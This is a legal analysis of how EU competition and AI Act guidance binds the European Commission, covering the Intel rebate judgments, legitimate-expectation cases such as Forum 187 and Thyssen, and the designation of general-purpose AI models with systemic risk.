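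After *Kotnik*, a regulator can err by applying its guidance too mechanically as well as by ignoring it. Suppose the data-centre regulator announces that it will designate every company with more than fifty sites, under a statute that leaves the choice to its discretion. That threshold would be a strong presumption. A company with sixty sites could argue that a failure at one would never spread to the others, and the regulator would have to consider and answer that argument. A company with forty sites could expect not to be designated unless the regulator had a reason that would apply to any similar company.

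### A hard case: the 2009 paper on enforcement priorities

Self-limitation applies readily to guidelines on calculating fines, but its effect is less clear when the regulator claims that it was only explaining how it picks its cases. The Commission made that claim about its paper on dominant companies, which it first released in December 2008 and published in the EU's Official Journal in February 2009.

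Article 102 of the EU treaty prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. The EU courts had long been hostile to loyalty rebates, which are discounts a dominant company gives to customers who buy all or nearly all of their supplies from it. In the 2009 paper, the Commission took a more economic approach. In pricing cases, it would "normally only intervene" if the conduct could hamper a competitor as efficient as the dominant company.

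Suppose a computer maker needs 100 chips. It will buy at least 80 from the dominant supplier because its customers insist on that brand, so other suppliers can compete only for the remaining 20. The dominant supplier charges €100 a chip but takes €10 off every chip if the computer maker buys all 100 from it. The 100 chips then cost €9,000.

If the computer maker buys 20 chips elsewhere, it loses the discount and pays €8,000 for the other 80. To match the offer, a rival would have to sell its 20 chips for no more than €1,000 in total, or €50 each. If the dominant supplier's chips cost €60 each to make, a rival with the same costs would lose money, and the rebate fails the test. But if rivals could compete for 50 chips, they could charge up to €80 each, and the rebate would pass. The result depends heavily on how many of the customer's orders are open to competition, which is hard to estimate.

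#### Did the Commission have to apply the test?

Petit argued that the Commission's guidance paper bound it in every pricing case opened after the paper's adoption, until the Commission withdrew it. He relied mainly on *Dansk Rørindustri* and on later cases in which the courts had held the Commission to its notices on other subjects, such as how to define a market. He also cited the December 2008 press release, in which the Commission promised to "fully apply" the approach to future cases. Juliane Kokott, an adviser to the Court of Justice, had said that the Commission had undertaken to carry out the paper's test "as a rule".

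Wouter Wils, a Commission official, took the opposite view in articles that Petit quotes. The Commission had said in its guidance paper that it did not intend the paper as a statement of the law. According to Wils, the efficiency test helped the Commission decide whether a case was a priority, not whether a company had broken Article 102. He also thought the Commission could not decide in advance to ignore whole categories of conduct, so it had to be able to consider each case on its merits.

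The Commission had added a disclaimer that its paper was not a statement of the law. Petit thought this was irrelevant, because no guidance can be one. He argued that the Commission limits its discretion when it publishes a rule for choosing cases, just as it does when it publishes one for setting fines. He accepted that it could depart from the paper's test in exceptional cases if it gave reasons. The Commission had already included one exception in the paper, for cases where even a less efficient competitor puts useful pressure on a dominant company.

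Petit has the better argument about whether the doctrine applies. A regulator has more discretion in choosing its cases than in almost anything else it does, so a rule about that choice is a natural way for it to limit its own discretion. The later *Kotnik* judgment also suggests that the Commission can consider the merits of each case and still have to follow its guidance as a general rule.

His position is weakest in court. A company that has broken Article 102 would be asking judges to annul a correct finding because the Commission should have spent its time on something else, and they might well be reluctant to do that. A company facing designation would be in a better position, because it would be challenging the regulator's choice itself.

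There is also a practical objection, which Petit acknowledged. If the test is a way of choosing cases, the Commission has to run it before deciding which ones to pursue, including on many that it will then drop. Treating the test as a standard for liability would have taken fewer resources, because the Commission could have run it only in cases that deserved a full investigation.

### What the Intel judgments decided

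The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion on 13 May 2009, less than three months after the paper appeared in the Official Journal. It found that Intel had given Dell, HP, NEC and Lenovo rebates for buying all or nearly all of certain processors from Intel, and had paid the retailer Media-Saturn to sell only computers with Intel processors. It also found that Intel had paid HP, Acer and Lenovo to delay, cancel or restrict the sale of products with processors from its rival AMD. The judges call these last payments "naked restrictions".

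The Commission maintained that its 2009 guidance paper did not apply because the case had begun years earlier. It still carried out the efficiency test, in an analysis of about 150 pages, and found that an equally efficient rival could not have matched Intel's rebates. Cleary Gottlieb's *The EU General Court's Intel Judgment* notes that the Commission said it ran the test "for completeness".

In 2014 the General Court dismissed Intel's challenge. It agreed that the paper did not apply and, according to CMS's *Landmark Judgment on Abusive Discounts*, held that Intel had no legitimate expectation that the Commission needed the test to prove its case. Since the court thought the Commission could condemn the rebates without the test, it saw no need to check whether the Commission had done it properly.

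The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2017. As the Court of Justice (2024) later summarised it, the test had played a real part in the Commission's assessment of the rebates, so the General Court had to consider Intel's criticisms of it. The 2017 judgment also requires the Commission to analyse whether a dominant company's rebates could shut out competitors if the company submits evidence during the investigation that they could not.

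When the case came back, the General Court (2022) left the findings about naked restrictions in place. The Commission had not run the efficiency test on them, and the court saw nothing in the 2017 judgment that required it to. But the court annulled the findings about the rebates, along with the entire fine, because the Commission had made too many mistakes in its test.

Some of the mistakes were about evidence. The Commission had not sufficiently proved its assumption that rivals could compete for only 7.1 per cent of Dell's orders. It had also applied figures for NEC from a single quarter to about three years. With Lenovo, the Commission had departed from the logic of its own test by in effect considering a competitor less efficient than Intel, rather than one as efficient.

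The Commission lost its appeal on 24 October 2024. According to *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment by the General Court* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024), the General Court must examine any argument that could invalidate the conclusions of the test. It need not consider whether the decision could survive on different reasoning that the Commission had not coherently set out in it.

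These judgments did not settle the dispute between Petit and Wils. The judges reviewed the efficiency test because the Commission had relied on it in the decision, not because the 2009 paper had promised its use. The General Court dealt with the paper directly in 2014, but held only that it did not apply to Intel's case. In *Post Danmark II*, the Court of Justice called the test "one tool amongst others", so the treaty does not always require it. Any general duty to use it would have to come from self-limitation.

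The Commission lost on the rebates, where it had run a test that it thought optional, but kept its findings on the naked restrictions without having run one. This outcome is a little perverse, since a cautious official might conclude that it is safer to skip optional tests. The 2017 judgment limits that strategy for loyalty rebates, because a company can force the Commission to analyse their effects by submitting its own evidence.

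The 2024 judgment would help the data-centre company. The regulator had written nothing about how likely the company was to fail, so it would struggle to argue for the first time in court that the missing assessment would have gone against the company. In the United States, after *Wages*, an agency has a somewhat better chance with such an argument.

### The replacement guidelines

The Commission eventually changed its guidance, as Petit had said it would have to. According to the European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU* (2026), it amended the 2009 paper in March 2023, published draft guidelines in August 2024 and adopted the final version on 3 September 2026. The last paragraph of the new guidelines withdrew the old paper, with effect 30 days after their publication in the Official Journal. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final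 guidelines* describes the final text as a middle course, in which the Commission softened the most contested parts of its draft but did not return to the more economic approach of the old paper.

The European Commission presents the new text as guidance on how to assess whether conduct breaks Article 102, so nobody can now argue that it is only setting priorities. But it also says that the guidelines mostly outline existing case law, and it accepts that the courts may interpret the law differently in future. Where the Commission is only repeating what the courts have held, it has little discretion to limit. The argument that it has limited its own discretion would be more useful to a company on questions the courts have not yet answered, where the Commission explains its own position.

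The Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* (2026) describes the new guidelines as "binding only on the Commission". The Commission says this less directly, writing that the guidelines do not bind national courts and authorities. It mentions its own duty to give reasons only in the footnote that cites *Dansk Rørindustri*.

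## Can a company rely on what a regulator led it to expect?

In the EU, the principle of legitimate expectations can protect a company that relied on a clear assurance from an authority, whether in a decision, a letter or even an answer to a parliamentary question. This can help a company that has no published rule to invoke, but the company has to show that it received a definite assurance and that relying on it was sensible. Under self-limitation, a company has to show neither, only that a published rule covers its case.

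The doctrines overlap when a published notice contains an assurance. Florin Coman-Kund and Corina Andone, in a chapter of Popelier, Xanthaki and colleagues' *Lawmaking in Multi-level Settings* (2019), cite Oana Stefan's view that Commission notices create legitimate expectations merely by existing. That view seems a little generous to companies, because the courts read assurances narrowly.

### The Belgian coordination centres

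The best-known success concerns the favourable tax rules that Belgium introduced in 1982 for coordination centres, which multinational groups set up to do support work for their other companies. The Commission examined the rules in 1984 and 1987 and found no State aid, according to the European Court of Justice's *The Court orders the partial annulment of the Commission's decision* (2006). Each centre needed a ten-year authorisation, which Belgium renewed without difficulty if the centre still met the conditions.

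In February 2003 the Commission changed its mind and required Belgium to withdraw or amend the regime. A centre could keep its tax treatment until its current authorisation ran out or until the end of 2010, whichever came first. Some centres therefore had more than seven years to prepare, while those whose authorisations were just expiring had no time.

The European Court of Justice ruled in *Forum 187* (Joined Cases C-182/03 and C-217/03, 2006) that this second group had a legitimate expectation of a reasonable transitional period. The Court did not let these centres keep the regime, and it annulled the Commission's decision only to the extent that it gave them no time to adjust.

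### What a company has to show

An EU institution must have given "precise assurances" that led the company to hold justified expectations, in the Court of Justice's wording, which Lexxion's *Legitimate Expectations and the “Right” to State Aid* quotes. Information counts as an assurance if it is precise, unconditional and consistent, whatever form it takes. The General Court also requires it to come from authorised and reliable sources, as Phedon Nicolaides explains in Lexxion's *What is the Value of Informal Commission Communications?*

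The Belgian centres had precise assurances in the Commission's earlier decisions, but they also tried to rely on two weaker statements. In 2000 the Council, made up of the member states' ministers, had concluded that the regime should continue for all centres until the end of 2005. The Court dismissed this as "an aspiration of a political nature". The Commission had also proposed that date to Belgium during its investigation, but the centres could not rely on the proposal because Belgium was free to reject it.

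In 2020 the General Court held that investors in a Spanish tax scheme for buying ships could not rely on a letter from the Commission's competition department, because it was not a precise, unconditional and consistent assurance that the scheme was lawful. The department had written that it was not considering further measures "at this stage" and that the scheme did not discriminate against shipyards in other member states. The investors also cited a Commission notice under which depreciation rules open to all companies are not State aid, but the Spanish scheme was not open to all companies.

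Conditions attached to an assurance can weaken a company's ability to rely on it as much as vagueness can. In *Langnese-Iglo v Commission* (1998), an ice-cream maker had a comfort letter, which informally indicated that the Commission saw no reason to act against the company's agreements. The Commission had reserved the right to reopen the case if the law or the facts changed appreciably. It later did so, relying partly on facts that existed before the letter but that it learned only afterwards. The Court of Justice allowed this. The reservation therefore also covered facts the Commission had not known when it wrote the letter, although a company might have read it as covering only new developments.

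Consistency mostly matters when a company has dealt with several officials. Some companies that had been in contact with the Commission several times argued that it had infringed their legitimate expectations by giving them inconsistent information. The General Court dismissed the claim, according to Lexxion. The inconsistency weakened their case, because a company that receives conflicting information has reason not to rely on any of it. In *Forum 187*, by contrast, the Commission had taken the same view of the Belgian regime in 1984, 1987 and 1990.

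#### Who can give an assurance?

The General Court was more favourable to the Spanish investors on this point. It asked whether the recipient could reasonably assume that the official spoke with the authority of the post. According to Lexxion's summary of the judgment, it matters whether the official is generally responsible for the subject, uses official letterhead and avoids presenting the views as personal, and whether the authority corrects any false impression. A letter from the most senior official in the competition department could in principle create a legitimate expectation, even though it was addressed to the Spanish authorities and the investors had only learned of its contents.

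A company can rely much less on an assurance from an institution that lacks power over the matter. The Belgian centres could not use the Council's conclusions against the Commission, because the Court expected them to know that the Commission had the power over State aid. Even an assurance from the institution with the relevant power does not bind everyone else. In *Nv L'Oreal And Sa L'Oreal v Pvba De Nieuwe Amck* (1980), the Court held that a letter from a Commission official did not bind national courts, which could take it into account only as a fact.

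#### What should a prudent business have noticed?

A company also loses if a prudent and alert business could have foreseen the change. In *Case C-248/89* (1991), the grain and oilseed trader Cargill challenged the withdrawal of a measure that had set the wrong subsidy amount. The European Court of Justice upheld the withdrawal because the error was too obvious for the traders to have missed and the authorities had acted within three months of the judgment that revealed the problem.

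The Commission made a similar argument in *Forum 187*, claiming that the centres had been given plenty of warning. The Court answered that even if the warnings had undermined their confidence in the regime, they could still expect time to adjust. The Commission had published its decision to open a formal investigation in June 2002 and ended the regime the following February, which was too soon for a prudent business to rearrange ten-year tax and investment plans.

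#### Can an official promise not to apply the law?

The European Court of Justice's *Thyssen v Commission* (1983) shows why a company should be careful about relying on even a very clear promise. In 1980 the Commission was limiting steel production through quotas. It first gave Thyssen a quota that was too low, then corrected it on 17 December, too late for Thyssen to use its full allowance that quarter. In the next quarter Thyssen exceeded its quota by 3,851 tonnes to supply a steelmaker it partly owned. The Commission fined it 288,825 ECU (a forerunner of the euro).

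Thyssen claimed that senior Commission officials had promised not to fine it. The Commission denied this, and argued that in any case only the Commission itself or an authorised commissioner could make such a promise. Without settling either dispute, the Court held that no official can validly promise not to apply Community law, so the promise could not have created a legitimate expectation even if made.

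The infringement stood, but the Court still cut Thyssen's fine to 5 ECU because the Commission's delay had stopped the company from producing steel it was entitled to produce.

### Why do most claims by companies fail?

Companies often plan around a policy that suits them, though nobody has promised that it will last. In *Italy v Council C-340/98* (2002), the Court of Justice held that businesses cannot legitimately expect a situation to continue if EU institutions have the discretion to change it. The case concerned sugar prices, which the institutions had to set afresh every year. The pipe makers in *Dansk Rørindustri* failed for the same reason when they argued that they could rely on the Commission's old fining practice.

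This rule is hard on companies whose investments take many years to pay off. But without it, any policy would become a promise to whoever benefited from it, and an authority could not correct a mistaken policy. The rule also puts the risk on businesses, which can at least spread it by avoiding investments that only make sense under one policy.

*Forum 187* qualifies the rule. An authority may change its policy, but it may have to give people who relied on its earlier assurances time to adapt. Whether it must do so depends on the public interest. In *Affish* (1997), the Commission had banned fish products from Japan after inspectors found hygiene problems, and an importer wanted an exception for goods already on their way. The Court held that public health took priority. No such interest counted against the Belgian centres in *Forum 187*, because the Commission could not explain how a transitional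 period would harm the Community's interests and had already given one to other centres.

### What can a successful company get?

A company that relied on a regulator's position may get only time to adjust. After *Forum 187*, the Commission amended its transitional rules for centres whose authorisations had expired between 17 February 2003 and the end of 2005 (European Commission, 2007). The amendment came more than four years after the original decision and left in place the finding that the regime was State aid incompatible with the common market.

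A court can also annul a decision outright. In early 2006 the Commission told members of the European Parliament that a Spanish tax deduction for buying shares in foreign companies fell outside the State aid rules. It later decided that the deduction was unlawful aid, but in decisions of 2009 and 2011 it let companies keep the deduction for certain earlier purchases to protect their legitimate expectations. In 2014 it tried to recover the tax companies had saved on indirect purchases, made through foreign holding companies.

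The General Court annulled the Commission's 2014 decision because the Commission had given companies rights in its earlier decisions and had not shown that those decisions rested on inaccurate information, according to Agence Europe's *General Court annuls a 2014 Commission decision*. The European Court of Justice's *The Court of Justice confirms annulment of the Commission decision* (2025) reports that the Commission appealed and lost. The Commission's earlier decisions expressly covered both direct and indirect purchases.

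This is the strongest recent example of a company holding the Commission to its word, but it doesn't help much with informal assurances, because the companies relied on formal decisions with plain wording. The passages of the judgment that appear in Lexxion's *The Principles of Legal Certainty and Protection of Legitimate Expectations* mostly concern legal certainty, the related principle that people must be able to tell their position from a legal text.

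Damages are rarer. An EU institution may have to pay compensation if it seriously breaches a rule that protects individuals and causes them harm. Lexxion's *Faulty Interpretation of the Concept of State Aid* discusses a case in which the Commission's misreading of the State aid rules could be such a breach. In *CNTA* (1975), the Court held the Commission liable in principle to a French exporter for abolishing payments that protected exporters from currency movements without any transitional measures. The following year, the Court awarded the exporter nothing because it had suffered no currency loss.

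### Why does this almost never work against the US government?

In ordinary American law, estoppel prevents someone from going back on a statement after another person has reasonably relied on it and suffered as a result. People have often tried to use estoppel against the federal government, but the Supreme Court has consistently rejected these claims.

In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a woman asked a Social Security official whether she qualified for a benefit. He wrongly told her no and didn't recommend that she apply in writing anyway, even though the agency's claims manual instructed officials to do so. She applied about a year later and lost some of the benefit as a result. The Supreme Court refused to make the government pay her the lost money, because the statute required a written application and the manual had "no legal force".

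In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), a provider of home health care under Medicare, the public health insurance programme, asked the private insurer that handled its claims whether it could keep certain federal grants without a reduction in its Medicare payments. The insurer told it several times that it could. The government later demanded the money back. The Court held that the provider had lost only money it should never have received, and that the provider had been unreasonable to rely on spoken advice from an intermediary with no power to decide the question.

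In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), a retired navy welder asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. A navy employee gave him out-of-date information, including an old form, and he lost six months of payments by relying on it. The US Supreme Court held that the government cannot pay money that Congress has not authorised, whatever its employees have said. The Court noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed, but it declined to rule out estoppel altogether. It also worried that the government would give the public less information if it had to honour its employees' mistakes.

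A company fighting a designation would be in a slightly better position than the welder because it would not be asking for public money, but it would still have to overcome the Court's general hostility to estoppel. It would probably do better to argue, as in *Regents*, that the agency had ignored the company's reliance on an earlier policy, though an official's remark usually does not count as a policy.

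American and EU courts agree that an official cannot waive a statute. The main difference is that an EU court can give a company time to adjust, whereas estoppel would require an American court to hold the government to what its employee said.

### An email from the AI Office

Informal contact is a deliberate part of how the European Commission supervises AI models. In the Guidelines, the Commission writes that the AI Office "encourages close informal cooperation with providers during the training" of their models. On the web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, it adds that it expects providers to collaborate informally with the AI Office's technical staff. Providers must submit formal documents, such as notifications, through a separate secure platform.

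Suppose a provider plans to train a model with 6 × 10^24 floating-point operations, which is below the Act's threshold of 10^25. The provider describes its plans to the AI Office, and a member of the technical staff replies by email that the model "should not need" systemic-risk treatment. The provider cancels a contract with outside evaluators and releases the model. A year later the model has tens of millions of users and can operate other software with little supervision. The Commission then uses the Annex XIII criteria to designate it as a model with systemic risk.

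The email is not very precise. "Should not need" sounds like a prediction, and the official may only have meant that the planned computation was below the threshold, which was true. The provider would have a better case if the official had written that the Commission would not use its power of designation.

The claim most clearly fails the requirement that the assurance be unconditional. The official was commenting on a planned model, before anyone knew how many people would use it or what tools it would have. After *Langnese-Iglo*, the Commission could also argue that it may consider existing facts that the provider left out. Even a formal decision would not have protected the provider permanently, and a staff member's email can hardly have promised more than that. When a provider above the threshold persuades the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk, the Commission still requires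 it to notify again if the facts change substantially, and says that it may designate the model later.

Whether the assurance was consistent would depend on what else the provider had heard. If another official had warned it that the Commission was watching models of this kind, the first email would lose most of its value. The Commission would also point to the Guidelines, where it says that the level of capability that counts as high-impact is not fixed.

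The provider's best arguments concern the source. The official worked on the subject, wrote from a Commission address and did not describe the view as personal, and the Commission had encouraged this kind of contact. That might be enough under the General Court's approach in the Spanish shipping case. The Commission would answer that that case concerned the head of a department, and that the provider should have known that technical staff do not decide on designations. It is unclear who would win this point.

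A prudent provider would also have read Article 51, which lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative. It would have asked what the official meant before cancelling the evaluators' contract. The cancellation shows that the provider relied on the email, but not that it was sensible to do so.

Whether the assurance contradicts the law depends on the model. The Commission has some discretion over whether to designate a model below the threshold, so the official was not obviously promising to break the law. If the provider had planned to use 3 × 10^25 operations and the official had told it not to bother notifying the Commission, the claim would fail under *Thyssen*, because the Act itself imposes the duty to notify and no official can waive it. The same problem could arise below the threshold if the model turned out to have high-impact capabilities, since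 it would then have systemic-risk status under the Act even without a designation.

Even if the provider managed to meet every condition, it would be unlikely to escape designation permanently, but it could more realistically ask for time. A provider has to comply from the moment the Commission informs it of a designation under Annex XIII, and it can't evaluate a large model immediately. *Forum 187* supports a short transitional period, especially if the Commission has given one to other providers. But the Commission could cite *Affish* and argue that the risk is too serious to wait. The provider might then offer to take the urgent safety measures at once and ask for a few months to do the rest.

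The email might be more useful if the Commission later fined the provider for complying late. The EU courts can reduce fines under the AI Act and could take into account that the AI Office had contributed to the delay. *Thyssen* offers some support for this, although the Court reduced that fine because the Commission had corrected the quota late, not because of the alleged promise.

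## What do the Commission's AI guidelines commit it to when it designates a model?

The Guidelines don't commit the Commission to very much on designation itself. Their five short paragraphs on the subject mostly repeat the AI Act. The Commission was more definite about how providers should count training computation, and about how it will treat a provider's claim that a model above the 10^25 threshold is an exception. As a result, a provider whose model crosses the threshold can hold the Commission to more than a provider whose model the Commission designates.

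### Which text is in force?

The European Commission published the Guidelines on 18 July 2025, after a month of public consultation, but that day it approved only "the content of the draft". The Commission often does this when a text is ready only in English, then formally adopts the text once it has the translations. The download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), offers the text in all 24 official languages but lists no separate act of adoption.

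The Commission tells AI providers that it "has issued" the Guidelines and that they will guide enforcement. So it probably could not succeed in arguing that they are still a draft, like the leniency notice on which two of the pipe makers could not rely.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, exactly a year later than the Commission does. This looks like a mistake, because the Commission's press release on the start of enforcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), refers to the guidelines for providers without mentioning a new version. The AI Office has also answered questions about systemic-risk classification in a separate document, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. A provider could cite those answers too, though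 it might have to show that the AI Office was speaking for the Commission.

### How firmly does each clause bind the Commission?

The grades below are predictions of how a court would apply the conditions for self-limitation to each clause.

| Paragraphs | What the Commission wrote | How far could it bind the Commission? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | It will base enforcement on the Guidelines, but each case needs its own assessment | Moderately |
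| 36 | It will hear the provider and give reasons before it refuses a rebuttal | Strongly, mostly because EU law already requires this |
| 37 | A rebuttal must "manifestly" call the presumption into question | Weakly, because the word is not in the Act |
| 38 | High-impact capabilities are not a fixed level | Hardly at all |
| 39 | It will consider computation, benchmark scores and other signs of capability | Moderately, because it gives no weights |
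| 40 | Safeguards are no reason to exempt a model | Moderately, and against providers |
| 42 | An accepted rebuttal ends the extra duties but does not rule out a later designation | Strongly on the end of the duties, not at all on the future |
| 43–47 | It may designate models under Annex XIII | Weakly, except on when the duties start |
| 53 | Some internal uses count as placing a model on the market | Weakly, because these are examples of what the Act means |
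| 116 | It may amend or withdraw the Guidelines | Hardly at all |
| 118–123 | Providers can leave certain computation out of their totals | Strongly against a fine, less so against the status itself |

#### Is designation "enforcement action"?

In paragraph 9 of the Guidelines, the European Commission commits to basing its "enforcement action" on them. It could argue that designating a model is not enforcement. The AI Act allowed it to designate models from 2 August 2025, a year before it could fine anyone, so the two powers are separate.

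It would be a narrow reading to say that the Guidelines bind the Commission when it enforces the Act but not when it designates a model. The sentence about enforcement also describes the Guidelines as the Commission's "interpretation and application" of the Act, and the part of the Guidelines on enforcement mentions the power to designate models. A regulator can also limit its own discretion through guidance that doesn't use the word "enforcement". A provider would find it harder to identify a rule about designation that is specific enough to apply.

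#### Counting computation

The guidelines are most precise in the annex on training computation. The European Commission wants providers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 samples of training data with an AI model and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. It need not count computation for safety tests, or for experiments that only informed its engineers. It can also leave out the training of the "parent" model in distillation, where engineers use one model, usually a larger one, to train another.

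Suppose one company trains a large model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and another company distils it into a small model with 4 × 10^24. The small model is well below the threshold, although it may have much of the large model's ability. If the Commission fined the second company for failing to notify it, arguing that the large model's training should have counted, the company would have an excellent defence.

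The small model's provider would have a weaker defence against the systemic-risk status itself. What counts as training computation depends on the meaning of the Act, and the Court of Justice could decide that the Commission's list was too generous. The Commission could also designate the small model under Annex XIII. If one company had made both models, the Commission might treat them as the same model, because it regards a provider's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle. The Guidelines don't explain how this fits with the rule on counting training computation.

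Providers may also use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could have used 10.4 × 10^24, which is above the threshold, and still have followed the Guidelines. It would have to notify the Commission once it found out.

#### Contesting the status of a model above the threshold

A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. In paragraph 36 of the Guidelines, the European Commission promises to send the provider a draft decision before rejecting this argument, give it access to the Commission's file and explain the final decision. A provider denied a hearing would rely first on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees one, and only then on the Guidelines.

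In paragraph 39 of the Guidelines, the European Commission writes that it "will take into account" how far the model's computation exceeds the threshold, and that it will also assess other elements that affect capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark scores. If a provider submitted strong benchmark evidence and the Commission ignored it, a court could see that the decision departed from the Guidelines. The Commission would still have done what it promised if it considered the scores and found them unpersuasive.

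The European Commission also says that a provider cannot escape the status by pointing to safeguards it has built or plans to build, because the model still poses risks that someone has to manage. The provider can instead use those safeguards to help meet its duties under Article 55. This clause is bad for providers, but it also limits the Commission. If the Commission exempted one company's model because of its safeguards, it would depart from its own rule, and other companies would want to know why.

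#### How strong does a rebuttal have to be?

Under Article 52 of the Act, a provider must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception. In paragraph 37 of the Guidelines, the European Commission says it will check whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The word "manifestly" is not in Article 52, and the Commission seems to have borrowed it from the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest digital platforms, where it does appear.

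ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tried to meet that standard after the Commission designated it as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. Among other things, it argued that most of its market value came from its business in China. In *ByteDance v Commission* (2024), the General Court upheld the designation, reasoning that the company's worldwide value reflected its financial capacity and its potential to make money from its many European users. The court also rejected ByteDance's complaint that the Commission had treated it unequally by accepting rebuttals for other companies' services, including Gmail and Samsung's browser.

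The Commission would no doubt cite this judgment against an AI provider. The provider could answer that the legislature put "manifestly" in the law applied in that judgment but left it out of the AI Act. That is a good argument, because the Commission can use guidance to explain how it will exercise its discretion but not to make a statutory test harder to pass. The Commission's best reply is that the AI Act allows exemptions only "exceptionally", which may have much the same effect as "manifestly".

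#### The paragraphs on designation

Paragraphs 43 to 47 of the guidelines repeat the European Commission's power to designate models under Annex XIII but give no order of steps, no weights and no minimum of evidence. In 2012, FSOC explained what each group of factors was for, so the judge in *MetLife* could check its decision against that explanation. The Commission's guidelines give providers no similar explanation to rely on.

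The European Commission had written in an earlier set of questions and answers that the AI Office "intends to provide further clarifications" on classification. That statement gave no assurance about what the clarifications would contain, and the Guidelines mainly clarified the computing threshold.

The guidelines' paragraphs on designation contain one useful commitment, which concerns when the extra duties start. If the European Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the duties start when it informs the provider. If it designates a model because the provider crossed the threshold and failed to notify, the duties run from when the model acquired high-impact capabilities, and the provider may also be fined. A provider could cite this passage against the Commission if it tried to backdate an Annex XIII designation.

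#### Changing the Guidelines

In paragraph 116 of the Guidelines, the European Commission promises to review them when experience, technology or court rulings make that necessary, and says it may then amend or withdraw them. It encourages outsiders to respond to "future calls for public consultation" but does not promise to hold one. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), by contrast, bound itself by regulation not to change its guidance without notice and comment.

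The Commission could therefore amend the Guidelines first and designate a model soon afterwards. After *Dansk Rørindustri*, a provider would probably fail if it argued that it had trained its model under an earlier version. A provider that had received specific assurances might at least get time to adjust.

### Has the Commission designated a model yet?

The Commission appears not to have designated any model under the AI Act by early December 2026. No Commission announcement or major news report up to then mentioned such a designation, and the Commission named no model when it announced the start of enforcement. ChatGPT's designation in August was under the Digital Services Act and did not determine whether any of OpenAI's models pose systemic risk under the AI Act.

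The Commission has had little need to designate models so far, because the computing threshold covers the largest ones without a Commission decision. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office was therefore already treating some models as posing systemic risk. The Act's scientific panel, whose 60 experts can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began.

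The criteria for designation may stay vague for some time. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Luca Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had "de-prioritized" several implementing rules in an internal document, including the criteria for designating a model with systemic risk. It was unclear whether this meant the Commission would adopt none of them in 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). The Commission can decide when to proceed where the Act sets no deadline.

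The Commission can specify and update the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act. It can depart from the Guidelines in an individual case if it has good reasons, but it could not do the same with a delegated act, which is law. Without a delegated act, providers have only the Act's list of factors and the five paragraphs.

Outside experts working with the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), also wrote six reports on how to categorise models and when they might pose systemic risks. The JRC (2025) says the work informed the Guidelines. A provider might want to cite one of the reports as the proper method, but the Commission has never announced that it will apply them, so they don't limit its discretion. They would be more useful as evidence that the Commission had overlooked a technical point.

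The Commission made reviewing the computing threshold a priority, according to LexisNexis. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would cross it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

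If the Commission raised the threshold tenfold, models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would lose the presumption. Some would still concern the AI Office because of their capabilities or number of users, and the natural way to cover them would be to designate them under Annex XIII. The Commission would then make many more designation decisions under the vaguest part of its Guidelines.

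### A small model with many business users

In the earlier example, a provider emailed the AI Office about a model it planned to train with 6 × 10^24 operations. Suppose instead that the provider never sent that email, and that 12,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use the model. The Commission designates it under Annex XIII, mainly because of its reach.

Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market due to its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. The provider is over that figure and can't do much about it.

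An AI provider might dispute the Commission's count of its users, as companies have done under the Digital Services Act. In *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the fashion retailer argued that only customers who saw information from outside sellers should count towards the threshold of 45 million users. The General Court let the Commission count more than 83 million, because Zalando could not separate those customers from the rest. An AI provider with 12,000 users that thinks some of them are outside the EU should therefore keep records that prove it.

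Amazon argued that the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users breached its fundamental rights. The General Court rejected this in *Amazon EU v Commission* (2025) because the legislature could reasonably consider that platforms of that size pose systemic risks. But that Act makes the number of users enough for designation, whereas reach is only one of several criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. The Commission therefore still has to explain why a model below the computation threshold belongs in the same class as the most advanced ones.

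The provider's best argument from the Guidelines relies on paragraph 34, which addresses a different issue. There, the European Commission explains that a provider can show that its model poses no systemic risk by showing that it lacks high-impact capabilities, because systemic risks are "specific to high-impact capabilities". The provider could argue that a model that is merely popular therefore cannot pose a systemic risk, and that having 12,000 business users shows only that its model is popular.

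This argument would probably not be enough. Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model that has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission would say that paragraph 34 concerns rebuttals and cannot remove words from the Act. A court might still find Article 51 hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of systemic risk, which ties it to high-impact capabilities. But the court would then be interpreting the Act, and the Guidelines would not carry much weight.

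The provider would do better to challenge the Commission's reasoning. If the Commission counted business users, cited the presumption and stopped, it would have ignored most of Annex XIII. Its decision would then resemble FSOC's treatment of MetLife, in which FSOC added up exposures and assumed that damage would follow. But this challenge would rest on the Act, so the provider would hardly need the Guidelines.

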